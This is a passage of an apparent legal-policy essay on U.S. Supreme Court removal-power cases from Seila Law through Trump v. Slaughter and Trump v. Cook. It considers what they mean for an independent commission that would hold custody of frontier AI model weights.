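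Kagan also attacked the distinction between one leader and several. She argued that a president can supervise one person more easily than a group, so a lone director should threaten presidential control less than a commission does. Her argument is persuasive as a matter of management, but it was risky for anyone who wanted to keep the commissions. A reader who accepted both her comparison and Roberts's general rule would conclude that commissions were the more serious violation.

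### What was left for the commissions

*Seila Law* did not strike down any commission's removal clause. In a part of his opinion that two other justices joined, Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the Bureau's defect by making it a multimember agency. Justice Sotomayor quoted that suggestion in her *Slaughter* dissent.

Yet Roberts described the exception for commissions so narrowly that the modern FTC hardly fit it. He read *Humphrey's Executor* as a ruling about the FTC the justices had described in 1935, which assisted Congress and the courts. He added that their conclusion that it used no executive power had "not withstood the test of time". The modern FTC writes binding rules and sues companies for billions of dollars, which is substantial executive power by almost any measure.

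Kagan found it implausible that a Court that included Charles Evans Hughes, Louis Brandeis and Benjamin Cardozo had misunderstood what the FTC did. In 1935 the FTC could already investigate companies, make rules and bring enforcement actions. Roberts and Kagan agreed that judges would now call these powers executive. Roberts thought this discredited *Humphrey's Executor*, but Kagan thought it showed that the justices had approved removal protection for an agency with such powers, even if they explained their decision badly.

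Lower courts had to guess how far the Humphrey's Executor exception reached. According to the Supreme Court in 2026, judges and litigants had read it to cover all multimember agencies, only those balanced between the political parties, those with a modest amount of executive power, or only close copies of the 1935 FTC. Congress could not have known, when designing a new commission in these years, which features would protect its members from removal.

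The remedy in *Seila Law* mattered as much as the ruling on the director. When a court finds one provision invalid, it must decide whether the rest of the statute can stand (severability). Seven justices, including Kagan and the other dissenters, agreed to strike only the removal clause. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch would only have refused to enforce the Bureau's demand. The Bureau kept every power Congress had given it, but the president could now dismiss its director at will. The Court had applied the same remedy to the accounting board in 2010.

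Severing an unconstitutional removal clause avoids closing the agency, but it can leave an agency that Congress would never have created. Suppose legislators gave a commission the power to release AI model weights only because they expected its members to be independent. If a court severed the removal clause, the commission would keep that power, but its members would answer to the president.

*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) extended *Seila Law* to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and also had a single director with for-cause protection. The Court rejected the argument that the agency should be treated differently because it regulated only a few government-backed companies and had far less power than the Bureau. President Biden replaced the agency's director, Mark Calabria, on the day of the decision. The Court also held that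 the shareholders who had sued could not undo the agency's past decisions merely because the removal clause was invalid. They would have to show that the clause had harmed them.

### Whether custom did the work

Presidents seldom fired commissioners before 2025. Vermeule argues that unwritten custom, and not only the legal bar in *Humphrey's Executor*, explains much of this restraint. He also argues that a removal clause is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency to be independent in practice.

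He borrows the British idea of a convention, a regular pattern of political behavior that people follow because they feel bound to. The president's pardon of a turkey every Thanksgiving is only a habit, because nobody would punish him for skipping it. A politician may obey a convention because he fears retaliation from the other party or from voters, because he thinks a breach would be wrong, or because he never considers one. Courts do not enforce conventions directly, though British and Canadian courts may consider them when interpreting a statute.

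If removal clauses were what restrained presidents, then presidents should have dismissed members more freely at agencies without one. Of the 33 boards in the Congressional Research Service's count, 17 have no such clause. The SEC, the FCC, the FEC and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission all lack one. Under *Parsons* and *Shurtleff*, their members should have served at will. Lawyers and politicians treated these agencies as independent anyway, and Congress listed the SEC and the FCC as independent agencies in a statute on federal paperwork. In 2026 Justice Gorsuch, who voted to strike down the FTC's clause, acknowledged in his *Slaughter* concurrence that the SEC and the FEC had generally been independent in practice without one.

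The test favors Vermeule, but less clearly than it first appears, because many people thought the missing clauses existed. A federal appeals court assumed in 1988 that SEC commissioners had for-cause protection, and the Supreme Court decided the 2010 case on the same assumption because both parties accepted it. When John McCain promised during the 2008 campaign to fire the SEC's chair, commentators mocked him because they believed a president couldn't. Vermeule points out that the statute protected neither the chair nor the other commissioners.

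A president who wrongly believes that the law forbids a firing is still holding back because of the law. Vermeule answers that lawyers had picked up the belief from one another and not from the statutes, which makes it a convention. That is a fair account of how the belief spread, but it leaves open whether the belief would have lasted without *Humphrey's Executor*, which gave people good reason to think that commissioners in general had legal protection. If the convention depended on the law, it would weaken when the law changed.

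The chair of the Federal Reserve is a somewhat clearer case. The statute protects governors from removal without cause, but it does not say that the president needs a reason to demote the chair to an ordinary governor. In 1935 Congress adopted neither a House proposal that the chair serve at the president's pleasure nor a bankers' proposal that the chair be removable only for cause. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2001 that a president could demote the chair of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose statute has a similar gap. Yet when Vermeule wrote in 2013, no president had formally dismissed a Federal Reserve chair. According to a persistent Washington account, which Paul Volcker denied, President Reagan's aides pressed Volcker not to seek another term in 1987. If they did, they did so quietly, even though Reagan only had to decline to reappoint him.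 Vermeule takes the secrecy as a sign that the custom protecting the chair was strong.

Part of that strength came from the Senate, which has to confirm any new Federal Reserve chair. A president who fired the chair would face hostile hearings before he could install a replacement. This deterrent is weaker at the FTC, where the president picks the chair from the sitting commissioners without a Senate vote, and weaker still when he is willing to leave a dismissed commissioner's seat empty.

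Presidents may also have had little need to fire anyone. Ordinary turnover usually gave them a majority well before their first term ended, and by custom an outgoing FTC chair resigns soon after a new president names a successor. With a majority on the way, removing one or two holdovers was hardly worth a lawsuit. This would explain why agencies with and without removal clauses both saw few firings, with little role for either law or custom.

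Vermeule relies on the National Labor Relations Board for his claim that a removal clause is not sufficient. The board's statute allows removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, after notice and a hearing. Its members nevertheless vote fairly reliably with the party of the president who appointed them, and its rulings swing between unions and employers as administrations change. This shows that a removal clause does not produce neutral officials. But presidents cause the swing mainly by appointing new members, which the clause was not meant to prevent. A holdover from the other party who keeps voting against the president may be partisan, but she is also doing what a custody body would need her to do.

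Vermeule does not claim that conventions are unbreakable. After Thomas Jefferson stopped addressing Congress in person, presidents sent written messages for more than a century, until Woodrow Wilson ended the practice by speaking in person. A new commission with custody of AI models would have no long-standing convention of its own to protect it. It might benefit from some of the older commissions' standing, but only while presidents still respected the independence of those commissions' members.

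## The firings of 2025 and Trump v. Slaughter

In the first days of his second term, Donald Trump broke with the custom that had restrained earlier presidents. According to the Congressional Research Service, he has dismissed dozens of officials from commissions whose statutes allow removal only for cause. He mostly did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. His administration argued that he could disregard the statutes because Congress could not limit his reasons for removing officials. Members of at least eight agencies sued, and one of those suits led the Supreme Court to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

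| Body | Its work | Members dismissed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Reviews secret surveillance | Three Democrats, January 2025 | Lost its quorum |
| National Labor Relations Board | Settles labor disputes | One Democrat, January 2025 | Lost its quorum |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | Hears federal employees' appeals | One Democrat, February 2025 | Lost its quorum |
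| Federal Trade Commission | Enforces competition and consumer law | Two Democrats, March 2025 | Kept its powers, with only Republicans left |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Sets and enforces safety rules for consumer goods | Three Democrats, May 2025 | Only Republicans left |

### Dismissals and lost quorums

The NLRB needs three members to act, and it fell to two when President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025. For nearly a year it could issue no final decisions, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026), though its regional offices kept investigating some complaints and running workplace elections. The board regained its quorum on 7 January 2026, when two of the president's nominees joined David Prouty, the last Biden appointee, and gave Republicans a two-to-one majority. By custom, the board overturns its precedents only with three votes, and both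 new members indicated that they would follow that custom.

In its first published decision afterwards, the board ruled that regional directors may keep using their delegated powers even if it loses its quorum again, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026). That keeps routine cases moving, but at a custody body the same arrangement would leave staff in charge of a model with no working board above them, which would help any insider who wanted to take the model.

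The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from civil servants who think their agencies have fired or punished them unlawfully. It lost its quorum in 2025 after the president dismissed Cathy Harris, and stopped issuing final rulings in a year when the administration was firing many civil servants.

At the FTC, the president was already close to a majority. On his first day in office he chose a new chair, Andrew Ferguson. Lina Khan, the previous chair, followed custom and resigned a few weeks later, which left two Republicans and two Democrats while the Senate considered his nominee for her seat. Confirmation would have given him a three-to-two majority, but on 18 March 2025, before the Senate had voted, he dismissed both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and cited his authority under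 Article II. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously.

Because the FTC counts its quorum from the commissioners in office, the two Republicans could still use all of its powers. Dismissals at the labor board had stopped it from issuing final decisions, but those at the FTC only removed the commissioners who might have voted no. The same day, Ferguson defended the president's removal power as "necessary to ensure democratic accountability", according to Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026).

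In May 2025 the president also dismissed the three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, including Mary Boyle, and left two Republicans in charge.

Meanwhile, the White House had begun to supervise the commissions' work. For decades, presidents had made executive departments send their most important draft regulations for review to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office. Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed in February 2025, extended this requirement to many independent commissions. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) points out that he can now enforce the order by dismissing anyone who refuses to submit a rule. The order would matter less to a custody body, because its decisions to run or copy a model would seldom be regulations. The threat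 of dismissal would still apply to those decisions.

### The Supreme Court's interim orders

Wilcox, Harris, Boyle and Slaughter all won in the trial courts, which followed *Humphrey's Executor*. They lost their seats again because the Supreme Court suspended those judgments while the government appealed.

In *Trump v. Wilcox*, on 22 May 2025, the Court stayed the orders that had reinstated Wilcox and Harris, despite their argument that their boards would lose their quorums without them. It thought the government was likely to show that both boards used considerable executive power. It also concluded that letting a dismissed official keep using that power would harm the government more than being out of office would harm a wrongly dismissed official. On 23 July, in *Trump v. Boyle*, it stayed the order reinstating the product-safety commissioners and told lower courts to follow its interim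 orders in similar cases.

Slaughter had the best claim, since *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same clause in the same statute. On 2 September, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend her reinstatement, finding that the government had no prospect of winning while that precedent stood. The Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement anyway and took the case before the appeals court had decided it. Slaughter was out of office for most of the fifteen months between her dismissal and the final ruling.

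The interim orders also affected the argument over precedent. When Chief Justice Roberts overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, he cited recent disagreements among lower courts as evidence that nobody knew how to apply it. Justice Sotomayor answered that most of this confusion was about a year old and came from the Court's own emergency orders. Her point is fair about the lower-court cases, but Roberts also had older grounds for thinking the precedent unstable, including the Court's concession in *Morrison*.

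The Court's comparison of harms is worrying for a body with custody of frontier AI. The Court weighed the president's interest in control against the official's interest in her job, but did not consider what the remaining members might do in her absence that a later judgment could not undo.

### The argument from Article II

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president by six votes to three. Roberts began with the opening words of Article II, which place the executive power in "a President". In 1787 most state governors could act only with the consent of a council, and some delegates to the Constitutional Convention wanted a similar arrangement for the national government. The Convention chose a single president instead. Alexander Hamilton defended the choice by arguing that when several people share executive power, each can blame the others, and voters cannot tell whom to punish.

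Roberts repeated Taft's point in *Myers* that a president must work through subordinates, and reasoned that those subordinates use the president's power, not their own. If a president could not dismiss someone who used that power against his wishes, that person would hold part of a power that the Constitution gives to the president alone.

This argument conflicts with the purpose of a custody body. Roberts sees shared control over executive power as the defect the Framers set out to avoid, so improving the details of a commission's design would not answer his objection.

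Much of the historical dispute concerns the House of Representatives' debate of 1789, on which Taft had relied in *Myers*. A draft bill creating the department of foreign affairs stated that its secretary was "to be removable by the President". Members deleted those words because they seemed to grant a power that, in the majority's view, the president already had. Roberts concluded that if the power came from the Constitution, Congress could not limit it. Sotomayor replied that the House had settled only whether the president had a removal power, and had not discussed whether Congress could attach conditions to it. The deletion is good evidence that the House thought the power came from the Constitution. Roberts's conclusion that Congress could not limit it rests on a general view that Congress can never limit powers the Constitution gives the president, although he could also quote James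 Madison telling the House that it had no right to "diminish or modify" this one.

The dissenters pointed to early boards with some independence, such as the Sinking Fund Commission, whose members included the vice president and the chief justice. Roberts answered that most of its members were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could fire, and that the president could have removed the other two from the commission, though not from their main offices. On that view, Congress could not protect a custody body simply by filling it with people who hold secure positions elsewhere.

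Slaughter asked the Court to accept any limit on removal that Congress had reasonable grounds for. Roberts thought this would let Congress take over the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor observed that Congress had done nothing of the kind in ninety years. She added that courts could still stop Congress from obstructing the president's own duties in areas such as war and foreign affairs. Because of that exception, even a Court that agreed with her might have struck down removal protections for a body that could withhold an AI model from the armed forces.

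Roberts also questioned whether protected agencies were independent of politics. He argued that an agency the president cannot control becomes more dependent on Congress, and he quoted a 2001 article by Justice Kagan that made the same point. Any custody body that needs money from Congress every year faces this risk, though several hundred legislators would find it harder than a president to use a model in secret.

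### The FTC's powers and the questions left open

Roberts said the FTC exercises executive power when it writes rules with the force of law, when it investigates companies and decides cases against them in-house, and when it sues in federal court. He noted that its in-house orders can bind a company before any court reviews them, and that the FTC obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025.

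He stated the general rule: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power". This rule would plainly cover a custody body that could order a company to hand over its model weights, or fine it for keeping a copy. A body that held only models the government had built or bought would affect private parties much less. But the rule does not limit executive power to power over private parties. Slaughter conceded that the postmaster in *Myers* had purely executive duties, although a postmaster mainly runs a service. By the same reasoning, looking after a government-owned model might well count as executive work.

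*Humphrey's Executor* now supports only the principle that Congress may protect the members of a body from removal if that body uses no executive power. Roberts accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. He cited an earlier distinction between filing lawsuits, which is executive, and gathering information for legislators, which need not be. He also mentioned organizations chartered by Congress that have no government power, including the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University.

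The Court left several other questions for later cases:

- Some functions have traditionally been outside the executive branch, and the usual rule may not cover them. Roberts gave the Federal Reserve, the subject of *Trump v. Cook*, as an example.
- The president may or may not be able to dismiss the judges of specialized courts that Congress created outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court. The government itself agreed that they raise different issues.
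- Roberts invited the dissenters to argue against the Court's usual remedy, severing only the removal clause, in a case that presents the question.
- The Congressional Research Service adds that the Court did not address lower-ranking officers, whom agency heads appoint, or the job protections of ordinary civil servants.

Justice Thomas did not join the part of the opinion that left open the questions about the Federal Reserve and the specialized courts, but that part still had five votes.

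Some early summaries overstated the decision's scope. Holland & Knight (2026) described it as eliminating for-cause protection at the FTC, the labor board, the merit board, the FCC and others, but only the FTC's clause was before the Court, and the FCC's statute never had such a clause. The Congressional Research Service's more cautious reading, that similar clauses elsewhere are vulnerable, is better. The labor board's protection was already weak, because the D.C. Circuit had ruled in December 2025 that Congress could not give its members for-cause protection.

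### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a good test of what protection a body without executive power can have. It is also closer than the other four to an oversight body for frontier AI, because it examines programs that the public cannot see. Congress created it after the September 11 attacks to check that counterterrorism work leaves enough room for privacy and civil liberties. The five-seat board analyzes what agencies do and advises the president and Congress.

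On 21 January 2025, a White House personnel official emailed the board's Democratic members and asked them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten did not resign, and the president dismissed them. He also dismissed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, whose term was due to end within days. This left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member.

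Williams told a conference in February that the board was still "open for business". According to *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025), she explained that without three members the board could not officially open new projects, but its staff could finish those the full board had approved. One concerned safeguards on American surveillance that matter for data transfers from the European Union. The staff had also issued recommendations about the CIA when the board lacked a quorum in 2021 and 2022. But Williams added that the board would join the administration's inquiry into government efforts against disinformation, a subject Hendrix calls a priority for Trump and his movement. As the only remaining member, Williams could still speak for the board and influence what it examined.

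LeBlanc and Felten sued, but the board's statute has no provision on removal. Judge Reggie Walton still ruled for them on 21 May 2025. According to MeriTalk, he found that Congress had clearly meant to protect the members from at-will removal. The Supreme Court issued its *Wilcox* order the next day, and on 1 July a D.C. Circuit panel suspended Walton's ruling.

The D.C. Circuit panel's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) relied on the clear-language rule from *Shurtleff*. The *Wiener* exception did not help the two members because the privacy board does not decide individual claims. The panel also rejected the argument that the board would lose its quorum, because the Supreme Court had granted the *Wilcox* stay despite similar arguments.

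In August 2025 the Justice Department called it implausible that Congress had restricted removal when it rewrote the statute in 2007 (MLex, *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit then paused the appeal until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. When the case resumed in November 2026, the members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown its intent to restrict removal by moving the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting a clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026).

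The case shows how a watchdog's limited powers can leave its members with little protection from removal. Congress might be able to protect the board's members even after *Slaughter*, because the board gives no orders to private parties. But the board also does not judge claims, so a court is unlikely to infer a protection that Congress did not write down. A statute creating an AI oversight body should therefore include an explicit removal clause, even if the body only inspects and reports.

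The board's staff kept working and in April 2026 published a long report on Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications and that would lapse that month unless Congress renewed it. According to the Volokh Conspiracy post *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), the report found that the FBI followed the latest rules on searching for Americans' data 98.5 percent of the time, and that such searches fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. The report also raised the concern that reforms had made agents reluctant to run proper searches. The post, which favored renewal, described the report as a strong case for it.

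These facts are useful, and Congress would have struggled to gather them itself. Nothing in the summary suggests they are wrong. But none of the three dismissed Democrats was there to question the staff's conclusions or publish a dissent before the vote. When a program is secret, few people outside the board know enough to do so in their place.

### Sotomayor's and Gorsuch's warnings

Sotomayor argued that a commission's other safeguards depend on removal protection. Without it, a president can defeat a party limit by firing every member of the other party. He can also end a seven-year term at any time, so long terms no longer give members time to build expertise or keep policy steady. If he fires enough members, he can reduce a commission to its chair. She pointed to the FTC as proof.

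Roberts did not really dispute this. He answered that the Framers had never imagined agencies outside the president's control, so losing them could not count against his reading of the Constitution. Sotomayor's argument is sound as a prediction about how commissions will work, with one qualification. After firing an opponent, the president still needs the Senate to fill the vacancy, and if the party limit is enforceable, he cannot give the seat to a fourth member of his own party. These obstacles matter at an agency with a fixed quorum but hardly constrain him at the FTC.

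Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about the power presidents stand to gain. Over the past century, Congress gave the commissions broad authority to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed no president could direct them. The president can now direct all of that authority at once. Gorsuch asked whether a company out of favor with the White House, which might survive an FCC investigation, could also survive a new FTC rule against its business practices and a prosecution for a crime the SEC had just defined.

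He also described a ratchet in which Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority but needs two-thirds of both houses to take it back, because a president who likes the power will veto the bill. This is perhaps the most serious warning in the case for custody, because if a court severed a custody body's removal clause, Congress would need a veto-proof majority to take the models out of the president's reach.

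Gorsuch's remedy is for courts to limit how much rulemaking and judging power Congress can give agencies. That might restrain a president who used the FTC against a company, but it would do little to stop one who ordered a custody body to run a model for him, because he would not need to make a rule or judge a case.

Gorsuch also mentioned the staff. Most civil servants have considerable protection against dismissal, but the law exempts those in confidential or policy-making positions. In 2026 the administration moved tens of thousands more positions into that category, including some at independent agencies. Engineers who guarded model weights might keep their protection if Congress classed their work as technical, but a president would have reason to argue that it was confidential.

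### Party limits at the end of 2026

The Court did not rule on party limits in *Slaughter*. Legal 500 notes that the FTC still has its party limit and staggered terms. National Law Review says it is an open question whether courts will enforce either. It suggests that a president who can fire anyone should arguably also be free to nominate anyone, subject to Senate approval.

Party limits have a better chance of surviving than removal clauses did. Roberts objected that Congress had forced the president to keep people he could not work with. A party limit narrows the president's choice of nominees, but he can still dismiss any member or leave the seat empty. Fixed terms look safer still if courts treat them as maximums. Roberts described, without objecting to it, a proposal by James Madison for an official who would serve a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President".

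Empty seats are the more immediate weakness, because a president no longer has to wait for the other party's commissioners to finish their terms. He can now dismiss them and leave their seats vacant, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In November 2026 the FTC had two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Leadership Changes Continue* (2026) reports that on 9 November President Trump nominated Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, for Bedoya's old seat. If the Senate confirms him, the commission will have three Republicans and two empty seats, which the limit on members from one party allows.

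The FCC has also lost partisan balance, though through a fight over nominations. Democratic senators wanted the Senate to consider a Democrat alongside each Republican. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026) records that in April 2025 two of them, Jacky Rosen and Amy Klobuchar, tied their support for a Republican nominee, Olivia Trusty, to progress on a Democratic one. By November 2026 Anna Gomez was the only Democrat left, and the president had not renominated her. The committee then approved Danielle Thumann Severs as the third Republican while its Democratic members boycotted the meeting. TV Technology's *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair, replied that the law caps each party at three seats and does not require nominations in pairs. Cruz was right about the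 law. The pairing Democrats wanted was a convention of the kind Vermeule describes, and it failed once the majority saw no disadvantage in ignoring it.

The labor board is a partial exception. In April 2026 the president renominated Prouty, the Biden appointee, whose term ran to August, and nominated someone new for another seat, even though the law does not limit how many of the board's members may belong to one party.

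Mufarrige's Senate hearing was on 1 December. In *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*, Godoy (2026) describes the administration as racing to confirm its nominees before Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. A Democratic Senate could refuse to confirm any more Republicans. But it could not make the president nominate a Democrat, and if it confirmed one, he could dismiss that commissioner the next day.

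## Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The Federal Reserve is so far the only agency whose for-cause removal rule the Supreme Court has upheld since overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. The reason was mainly historical. Five justices saw it as the successor to national banks that early Congresses had kept out of the president's control. Any other agency, including a custody body for AI models, would need a similar historical predecessor or a different argument to receive the same protection.

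### How the Federal Reserve is built

The Federal Reserve consists of twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks, owned by the commercial banks in each region, and two national bodies above them. The Board of Governors supervises the system, and the Federal Open Market Committee sets monetary policy, mainly by steering interest rates. The committee's voting members are the seven governors and five of the regional bank presidents. The president of the United States appoints the governors but none of the regional bank presidents.

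The Board also sets its own budget and funds it by charging the regional banks, so Congress cannot pressure it by withholding an annual appropriation. In *Seila Law*, Chief Justice Roberts counted a similar freedom against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), he treated the Federal Reserve's budget as a sign of how far Congress meant to keep it from ordinary politics. The two positions are compatible because in *Cook* he was interpreting the word "cause" in a statute. But someone designing a new agency could not easily predict whether a court would count an independent budget for or against the agency.

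These arrangements depend heavily on the removal rule. The governors hold seven of the committee's twelve votes, so a president who could replace them at will could control interest rates even if the regional bank presidents all voted the other way. The original 1913 act also let the Board suspend or remove officers of the regional banks, which would give the president's governors power over the other five voters. Fourteen-year terms would not protect the governors, and the separate budget would shield the president's appointees from Congress.

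### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

President Biden appointed Lisa Cook to the Board in 2022 to finish another governor's term, and reappointed her in 2023 for a term that runs to 2038. On 20 August 2025, William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter to the attorney general that accused her of mortgage fraud. Pulte had no removal protection, because his agency had lost it in *Collins v. Yellen*. Less than half an hour later, President Trump demanded online that Cook resign. Two days later he told reporters he would fire her if she didn't, and on 25 August he sent her a dismissal letter. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Federal Reserve's 111 years.

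The accusation concerned two loans that Cook took out before she joined the Board. According to Justice Thomas's dissent in *Trump v. Cook*, she signed a $203,000 mortgage on a property in Michigan on 18 June 2021, and a $540,000 mortgage on one in Georgia fourteen days later. In each agreement she stated that the property would be her main home for a year. Lenders often charge less interest on a main home. Trump's letter called her conduct gross negligence at the least. Cook has denied the allegations, according to PBS's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). The justices never saw the mortgage documents, which neither side had put in the court record.

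Cook sued, and on 9 September a federal judge ordered the Board to let her stay while the case continued. The judge held that "cause" covered only a governor's conduct in office, and that the Constitution entitled Cook to notice and a hearing. The D.C. Circuit left the order in place, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend it. The justices postponed their decision and heard argument in January 2026. Cook kept her seat throughout, unlike Rebecca Slaughter.

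The government challenged the constitutionality of the FTC's removal rule in the other case, but not that of the Federal Reserve's. It told the justices that it accepted the long tradition of keeping monetary policy independent of the president. It argued only that Trump had complied with the statute and that judges could not stop him.

### What the majority decided

On 29 June 2026, the Court voted 5–4 not to suspend the order. Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined it. He thought accepting any of the government's main arguments would turn for-cause protection into at-will employment.

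The government claimed that the statute left it entirely to the president to decide what counts as cause, although it conceded that a court could intervene if he gave none. Roberts answered that judges cannot tell whether a president has given a cause without interpreting the word. Only the president can decide to dismiss a governor, but a court can review whether his reason meets the statute.

The two sides also disagreed about what "cause" meant. The government wanted it to cover any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, but not policy disagreements. Cook wanted to limit it to the grounds in other removal statutes, such as neglect of duty. Roberts thought the government's test too lenient and Cook's too strict. He did not fully define the word, but he required a "substantial threshold". He said judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how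 closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether it makes her unfit or the president just wants someone more agreeable. Otherwise, Roberts reasoned, a president could use any past mistake as a pretext, and governors would bear that in mind when they voted.

As a fallback, the government argued that a court could only award back pay once the case was over. Roberts disagreed, explaining that courts of equity (which issued orders instead of awarding money) historically could not finally decide who held an office, but could protect the person already in it until another court did. This might be the most valuable part of the ruling for a custody body, because a member who stays in office can still vote against releasing a model. But it helps only members whose protection is valid. In *Wilcox*, the Court doubted that the dismissed officials' protection was valid, and they had to leave office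 while they sued.

Roberts rejected these arguments and decided the case on a narrower ground. The Court had written in *Reagan v. United States* (1901), and repeated in *Shurtleff*, that an official with a fixed term must have notice and a hearing before removal. Roberts concluded that Congress had legislated against that background when it gave governors a fixed term and for-cause protection. Trump therefore had to explain the evidence to Cook, give her a way to respond and set a deadline. He could have done this through an exchange of letters, but a social media post telling her to resign was not enough.

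The hearing is a modest safeguard because the president who makes the accusation also considers the reply and makes the decision. But it slows him down and produces a record that a court can examine for signs of a pretext.

### The dissents

Justice Thomas thought that Trump had followed the statute and that the statute was unconstitutional anyway. In his view, "for cause" is the weakest protection Congress can give, and an accusation of mortgage fraud easily meets that standard. He pointed out that the clause does not mention a hearing. Congress had accidentally dropped the clause in 1933 and restored it in 1935, only a month after expressly requiring notice and a hearing for removing members of the National Labor Relations Board.

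Thomas's point about the wording is fair. He also dismissed the sentence in *Reagan* as a passing remark, since the officials in both *Reagan* and *Shurtleff* lost. Roberts replied that they lost because they had no fixed terms, so the rule did not help them. Roberts is more convincing, mainly because the government had already conceded that the same sentence required a hearing under statutes that list the grounds for removal. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could avoid the dispute in future statutes by specifying the procedure.

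On the constitutional question, Thomas argued that the Board plainly uses executive power. It sets the fees on debit-card transactions, bars individuals from working in banking, and can fine a bank $1 million a day for violating its reporting requirements. He reasoned that under the rule in *Slaughter*, the president must be able to dismiss anyone who does such things. He added that in 237 years the Court had never upheld an order blocking a president's removal of an executive officer.

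Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, objected that the majority had decided too much too soon. The lawsuit was 21 days old when it reached the Court, and the lower courts had barely considered most of the issues. He would have ruled for the president on the two questions the trial judge had answered, reasoning that misconduct before taking office can be a cause for removal and that a public office is not the holder's property. He took no position on whether the Federal Reserve's protection is constitutional.

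Justice Barrett thought the majority should not have reached that question, because the government had expressly given it up and neither side had briefed it. She also saw serious tension with *Slaughter*, in which she had joined the majority. She asked how history could support an exception if it also shows that the president must control everyone who enforces the law against private parties. She also asked whether all the Board's powers were close enough to monetary policy to qualify, and whether history might justify exceptions for other agencies.

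### What remained open

The majority left open whether Trump may fire Cook. The lower courts must still establish the facts about her mortgages and judge whether they amount to cause. Barrett read the trial judge's order as forbidding any removal over the mortgages, but the majority read it as blocking only the dismissal letter of 25 August, so the president could start again with proper notice.

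Trump responded the same day with a post that described the ruling as strictly procedural and promised "appropriate action immediately" (Mueller, 2026, *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor*). If he succeeds in removing Cook, he will fill a seat that would not otherwise have opened until 2038. Cook calls the mortgage allegations a pretext and says the president wanted her out because she would not give in to pressure over interest rates (Axios, *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*). Roberts's test would require a court to examine that claim if the president tries again to remove her.

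Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, called the decision "cold comfort" because it was so close and rested on procedure, according to News From The States. He is right that Cook's own protection is fragile. The constitutional ruling is somewhat firmer than the vote suggests, since only Thomas wrote that the removal rule was invalid, but Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett did not endorse the rule either. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh voted both to strike down the FTC's protection and to uphold the Federal Reserve's. The other three justices in the *Cook* majority would have upheld both.

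A president can also put pressure on the Federal Reserve without dismissing a governor. Mueller describes the attempt to remove Cook as part of a wider campaign against the central bank, and as one of several actions that caused friction between Trump and Republicans in Congress. Choosing the chair is another way to influence the Fed. Jerome Powell was chair when Cook sued, but not when the Court ruled. *Cook* concerned a governor's seat, so it did not settle Vermeule's question of whether a president may demote a chair who remains a governor.

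### The evidence that political control does harm

Roberts linked the financial panics of 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907 to the absence of an independent central bank. The 1907 panic brought down about 2,000 firms and 130 banks. But the country had no central bank at all during these panics, so they are good evidence for having an institution that can lend to sound banks in a crisis, and much weaker evidence that the president should not control it.

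Justice Jackson's concurrence addressed independence more directly. She cited a brief in which former Treasury secretaries argued that politicians favor quick growth because voters want it, while stable prices require unpopular decisions whose benefits come later. She added that past political interference had led to high inflation and even panic, and that the appearance of influence alone could do the same. Thomas replied that many people take a less favorable view of the Federal Reserve's record. None of the justices estimated how much inflation a given amount of political pressure causes, and nobody had to prove that independence was important because the government had accepted that it was.

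The argument about appearances applies less well outside monetary policy. A central bank works partly by convincing people that prices will stay stable, so even unfounded suspicion can do damage. With a frontier AI model, the main danger is that a president might actually misuse it, perhaps without anyone suspecting.

### The descent from the early national banks

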